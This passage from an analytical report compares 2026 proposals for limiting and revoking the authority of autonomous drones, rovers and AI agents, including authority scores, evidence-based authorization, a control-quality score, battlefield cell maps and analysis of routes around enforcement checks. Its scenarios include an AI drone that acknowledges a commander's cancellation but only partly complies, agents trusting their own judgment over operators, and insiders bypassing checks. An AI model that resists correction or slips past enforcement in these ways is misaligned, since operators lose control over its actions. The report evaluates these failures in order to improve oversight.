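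Separate profiles would also make political support easier to win. A utility could adopt the core and the grid profile without endorsing a weapons standard, and someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons could support those two documents while opposing the weapons profile.

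## Do any current proposals qualify?

Nobody appears to have written this core or its profiles. Six proposals from 2026 supply some of the parts, but none meets the whole five-part threshold. Burak Oktenli's proposal has the most exact text. He tries to supply the mechanism that he says policy lacks, using software that computes a machine's authority as a single score that changes with conditions.

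### A score for authority

Oktenli published the calculation in March as *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026). It has four inputs: operator quality, context confidence, environmental threat and sensor trust, which he writes as τ. The software combines them into a score A between 0 and 1:

A = base × gate × damping × τ

It then assigns the score to one of five tiers, T0 to T4. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency), makes the gate depend on sensor trust and the damping depend on how that trust is changing. A failing sensor can therefore lower the score in three ways.

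The table applies the formula to the patrol drone before and after its satellite navigation degrades. All the values are invented, and the example assumes that the other three inputs determine the base.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gate | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Damping | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Sensor trust, τ | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Authority score, A | 0.86 | 0.39 |

Sensor trust falls by a little over a third, but the score falls by more than half. If the five tiers divided the scale equally, the drone would drop from the top tier to the second lowest. If any factor is zero, the score is zero, so a drone whose sensor trust fell to zero would have no authority, however good its operator was.

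According to Oktenli, the formulas are complete enough for someone else to rebuild the software from the text. He also supplies ten test cases, so a second builder could check that both versions behave the same way at the boundaries. But these cases test only the calculation, so a program could pass all ten while connected to a weapon that fires regardless of the score.

A builder would also have to choose which version to follow. The March report has five tiers. The DARPA proposal has four levels, which limit a rover to 100, 50, 25 or 0 per cent of its speed. Oktenli's project page for the *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* describes four levels in one place and a "six-tier authority spectrum" in another. The H and M in HMAA also stand for different words in different documents.

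If the rover loses contact and its watchdog timer runs out, its motors stop and stay off until an operator sends a recovery command or somebody resets the machine. This rule would deal with the 14:41 problem, though a flying drone would need a safer response than stopping its motors.

The rover's authority level falls when sensor trust drops below 0.6 and rises only when trust exceeds 0.8, after a minimum wait. This follows Oktenli's advice to cut permission quickly and restore it slowly. But another rule allows at most two changes of level in any ten seconds, which could be dangerous. Read literally, it would let a rover under attack drop two levels but delay the third drop, which switches off the motors, until the ten seconds were up. Exempting downward changes would fix this, and the software may already do so.

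### Simulations, and a rover still to be tested

The March report describes a software model, and Oktenli lists formal proof and tests with real hardware as future work. The DARPA proposal does report some formal checking, in which a program explored 48,751 states of a model of the design and found that eight safety properties held. Such checking can expose bad transition rules, but it can't show that real sensors behave as the model assumes.

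The proposal also reports 350 simulated runs across seven kinds of fault. The rate of unsafe actions was 3.4% for HMAA with its sensor-trust component, 18.7% for Simplex (an older design that switches to a trusted backup controller), and 42.3% for a single on-off threshold.

These differences are large, but they depend on what counts as unsafe. For his planned physical tests, Oktenli counts a command as unsafe if it exceeds the speed or turning limit for the current authority level, which HMAA sets. By this definition, a rover that carried out a cancelled order within those limits would count as safe. If the simulations used the same definition, they partly measured how well each design followed HMAA's own rules.

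*Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) tests a drone version in a web browser. Across 250 runs, it detected collapses in sensor trust in under 200 milliseconds and changed authority level in about 150 milliseconds. As Oktenli notes, both figures come from a simulated clock, so they leave out delays in real processors and motors.

The next step is the rover, which costs less than $500. Oktenli's accompanying report, *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026), describes its assembly as in progress. The undated DARPA proposal calls the rover operational and sets out 75 physical runs. One success criterion is generous, allowing the real rover up to three times the simulated rate of unsafe actions. If the simulated rate were again 3.4%, the rover could break its limits with one command in ten and still meet that criterion. No physical results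 appear to be public.

Writing for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli asked for an enforcement layer that a programme office could require and a test range could exercise. A programme office could choose a version of HMAA and write it into a contract now, but a test range has only simulations to work with.

The score also depends on where its inputs come from. In *Sensor Attestation and Trust Anchoring (SATA)*, Oktenli derives τ from a chain of signed sensor records anchored in a security chip, which makes it hard for an attacker on the network to replay old records. He leaves physical attacks as an open problem, and a genuine satellite receiver fed false signals could still sign a false position. The rover's version of SATA compares sensors with each other and lowers trust when they disagree. This is a better defence against false signals unless the attacker can fool several sensors at once.

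### Can one number stand for authority?

HMAA's inputs describe the operator, the surroundings and the sensors, but they don't include the captain's order. If he cancels the order and nothing else changes, the score stays the same. A programmer could set operator quality to zero when the captain cancels, but the score would then be the same whether he had refused permission or fallen asleep.

A single number also doesn't show what has gone wrong. With the gate and damping both at 1, a drone with a base of 0.5 and sensor trust of 0.8 scores 0.4, and so does a drone with a base of 0.8 and sensor trust of 0.5. The first might need a fresh decision from its operator and the second a better position fix, yet both would lose the same permissions.

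Some permissions can't be ranked against each other. Suppose one drone may track vehicles anywhere in the valley but may not fire, while another may fire inside an area set by the captain but may not leave it. Neither has more authority than the other. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) allows for this by using a partial order, in which A ⪯ B means that A is no more permissive than B in any respect. Neither A ⪯ B nor B ⪯ A holds for these two drones, so their permissions are incomparable.

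*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a single Control Quality Score, which is the lowest of six measures of how well people control a military AI agent. A high value on one measure therefore can't make up for a low value on another.

| What can go wrong | Measure | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an order | How closely its interpretation matches the intended one | A scale for the distance between two meanings |
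| It accepts a correction but barely changes | Actual change in behaviour divided by intended change | A way to measure behaviour |
| It trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgment | The largest gap between its confidence and the operator's | Numbers for what the operator believes |
| Small steps add up to something irreversible | The share of an "irreversibility budget" that remains | A score for each action |
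| The operator loses track of what it is doing | Time since the last confirmed check | A maximum time |
| One compromised drone disrupts a swarm | The share of drones that respond and behave coherently | A test for coherent behaviour |

Above 0.8, the mission continues as normal. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they fall back on preset behaviour. Sahoo wants software outside the agents to enforce these limits.

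The second measure tests whether a system obeys an order or only acknowledges it, a distinction most of the standards ignore. To be certified, a system must make at least 90% of the intended change after a large correction. That might be enough for moving a camera, but after a cancellation, the missing 10% could mean that the system still fires a weapon.

The budget measure works less well as part of an overall score. If the captain's one shot used the drone's whole budget, the score would fall to zero as soon as the drone fired. The drone would then also have to stop tracking autonomously, even if its operator had perfect control.

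Sahoo supports the framework with a worked scenario involving eight surveillance drones at a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false data about a target. The commander tells them to ignore it, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time away. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.58, the commander resets some of the drone's beliefs, and the score recovers to 0.86 by minute 45.

This last figure is wrong by Sahoo's own formulas. The budget measure had already fallen to 0.71 and spending only accumulates, so the overall score could not go above 0.71 unless the commander added to the budget, which the scenario doesn't mention. The mistake is easy to correct, but even a simple simulation of the formulas would have exposed it.

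A score can still be useful if it only ever takes permissions away:

permission state = actions in the captain's grant ∩ actions the current tier allows

If the captain cancels and the message arrives, the grant is empty, and even a perfect score restores nothing.

### Evidence beneath a ceiling

Shajari's design is already built this way. In Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), a principal sets a ceiling, and current evidence and policy determine how much of it a system may use. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

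Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the state of the system and its surroundings. Suppose a test report shows that the patrol drone recognises trucks in clear air. In a dust storm the report is still valid but no longer applies. The drone would lose its permission to engage and could keep its permission to search, although neither its software nor the captain's order had changed.

ACCA raises a version number called the *authority epoch* whenever the permissions change. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, which raises the epoch to 42. At the last step before the trade, an enforcement point rejects the order, which then needs full approval again. The epoch check does the same job as Zhu and Wang's fence, using a number to show which approvals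 are out of date.

This works only if the enforcement point has the current epoch. A drone can raise the epoch itself when its own sensors detect dust. But if the captain cancels while the link is down, the epoch on board stays at 41 and the drone keeps accepting old approvals, so it still needs a lease.

ACCA also lets authority recover, up to the ceiling, when good evidence returns. A policy may require a person's approval first, but it doesn't have to. A rule for weapons would have to go into a separate profile for that field, and Shajari tests only a trading profile.

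The tests ran working code with a simulated broker. They covered refusing by default, reducing and restoring permissions, and rejecting out-of-date approvals. Shajari, an independent researcher, claims evidence for one field only. The tests support this modest claim, but they don't show how the code would perform under real radio jamming.

A related idea, *reconstructive authority*, relies less on stored approvals. Before every action, the software must establish again from current information that the action is permitted. If any of that information is missing, the software halts, tries to obtain it and checks again. It would rightly halt at 14:31, when the drone can no longer establish that an operator is present. But it would resume at 14:41, when the information becomes available again, without waiting for the captain's approval. To prevent this, designers would have to make the captain's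 approval since the outage part of the required information.

### Who could make it happen anyway?

All these designs work only if the action can't happen without passing the check. Wu and colleagues' method for finding routes round a check can test this. They define authority as the power to make something happen, legitimate or not, which is closer to what this report calls ability. They then look for each *minimal sufficient coalition*, a set of separately controlled parties who could cause the action together but couldn't if any one of them dropped out.

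Suppose the breaker controller's normal route requires approval from the engineer, the team that runs the controller and the team that runs the enforcement point, but a maintenance contractor can replace the software in both the controller and the enforcement point. The two minimal coalitions are then the three approvers together and the contractor alone. Adding a fourth approval to the normal route would slow ordinary work without restricting the contractor.

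A reviewer could apply the method to HMAA by finding out who can set operator quality to 1 or lower the 0.8 threshold. Wu and colleagues also distinguish control over an action from control over its official record. If the contractor kept the only log as well, investigators might never learn that the second route existed.

The analysis of the company protocol found that the Linux part of the system could not complete the protected action by itself. This is encouraging, because general-purpose software is often the easiest part to attack. But the analysis relied on the protocol's source material and did not include an attack on a working device. The method also has no rules for granting, ending or restoring permission, so it can be used to review a specification but could not serve as one.

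### Maps and national profiles

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, builds on what commanders already do and proposes dividing the battlefield into cells. A commander would give each cell a risk classification, a limit on autonomy and an end time. Each weapon would have a certified rating for the tasks it can do by itself. In an empty cell, a suitably rated drone could choose its own targets for a set period. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and others would need direct human control.

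The drone loads the map before launch, so it can apply the limits without a radio. When a designation expires, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new designation. Armies already use similar tools, such as no-fire areas and "kill boxes", which commanders turn on and off at set times. Every limit would also have an author, a timestamp and an expiry, which would help an investigator.

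The main weakness is revocation. If a family walks into an empty cell at 14:10, a drone without a link will keep treating the cell as empty until the period ends. Carey acknowledges that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work". Shorter periods would reduce the danger, but a drone out of contact would also lose its permission sooner.

Position errors are also a problem. Suppose the captain's box ends 150 metres from a village, and the drone's position error grows by 15 metres a minute after 14:33. By 14:43, the error has grown by 150 metres, too much to establish which cell a drone near that edge is in. Carey would refuse to certify a system whose uncertainty exceeds what a cell can tolerate. Because the error grows in flight, the drone would also have to repeat this check during the mission. Moving into a low-risk cell restores permission automatically, so a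 drone flying along a boundary could gain and lose it repeatedly.

Carey bases his case on the claim that requiring a human to approve every lethal attack is "effectively dead" after Ukraine, because jamming cuts the link and operators who must approve too many targets stop judging them. His argument against requiring approval for each shot is persuasive, but he goes too far in claiming that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. A lease on permission to fire also depends on a link, but when the link fails, the lease stops the weapon without implying that anyone has approved a target.

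Oktenli has a separate proposal for allies. In February, more than 200 Australian, British and American personnel tested about thirty autonomous capabilities in Australia. Earlier exercises had shown that the three countries' navies could control each other's machines. Oktenli warns in *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026) that two machines in one formation might treat the same contact differently because they follow different national rules. An ally's machine could also start a fight that the United States would have to finish.

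Under one proposal, each ally would publish a *national authority profile* listing what its systems may engage, when a human must review a decision and how to recall a pending action. Allies would also agree on one tested procedure for halting any of their systems, and on how to consult each other about attacks by autonomous weapons.

The colonel who borrows another unit's drone needs this kind of information. But Oktenli warns that visible differences between allies' rules would give an enemy "a map of where the alliance hesitates", and publishing the profiles would make those differences visible. Allies could avoid most of this risk by publishing the format and sharing the contents privately. The common halt procedure needs similar care, because an enemy who learned to imitate it could stop every ally's machines. The article does not define a format for the profile or a message for the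 halt.

### The six proposals at 14:41

The proposals all allow for permission to change during a mission, within limits that people should set beforehand, but they differ on what should change it. HMAA relies mainly on current conditions, ACCA on evidence, and Carey's map on place and time.

The table applies each proposal's own rules to the moment when the drone's link returns. The captain cancelled at 14:35, but his message has not arrived yet. The drone is inside the box and its sensors are working well again.

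| Proposal | May the drone fire at 14:41? | Evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAA, with the rover's rules | No, until an operator sends a recovery command or somebody resets it | The author's simulations | No record of who granted what |
| ACCA | Depends on a weapon profile that nobody has written | Working code with a simulated broker | No profile for weapons or grids |
| Control Quality Score, with checks every 15 minutes | Probably, because the next check is at 14:45 | One worked scenario | No agreed way to measure several inputs |
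| Battlefield map | Yes, until 16:00 | None | No early cancellation without a link |
| National profiles | Depends on the country | None | No format |
| Authority decomposition | Outside its scope | Analysis of one company's protocol | No rules for permissions |

None of the six proposals has published results from a physical machine. No second, unconnected team appears to have implemented any of them, so nobody has tested whether two builders would interpret the text the same way. The agreement between HMAA and the national profiles adds little support to either, because Oktenli wrote both.

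No standards body has adopted any of the current proposals. *OT Command Authority* (Morrison, 2026), which addresses who may command industrial equipment, is at least in a format that a standards body uses. It observes that work on identifying software agents and work on securing industrial control systems "do not meet". But it is only an individual draft at the IETF, and it expires on 23 January 2027 unless Morrison renews it.
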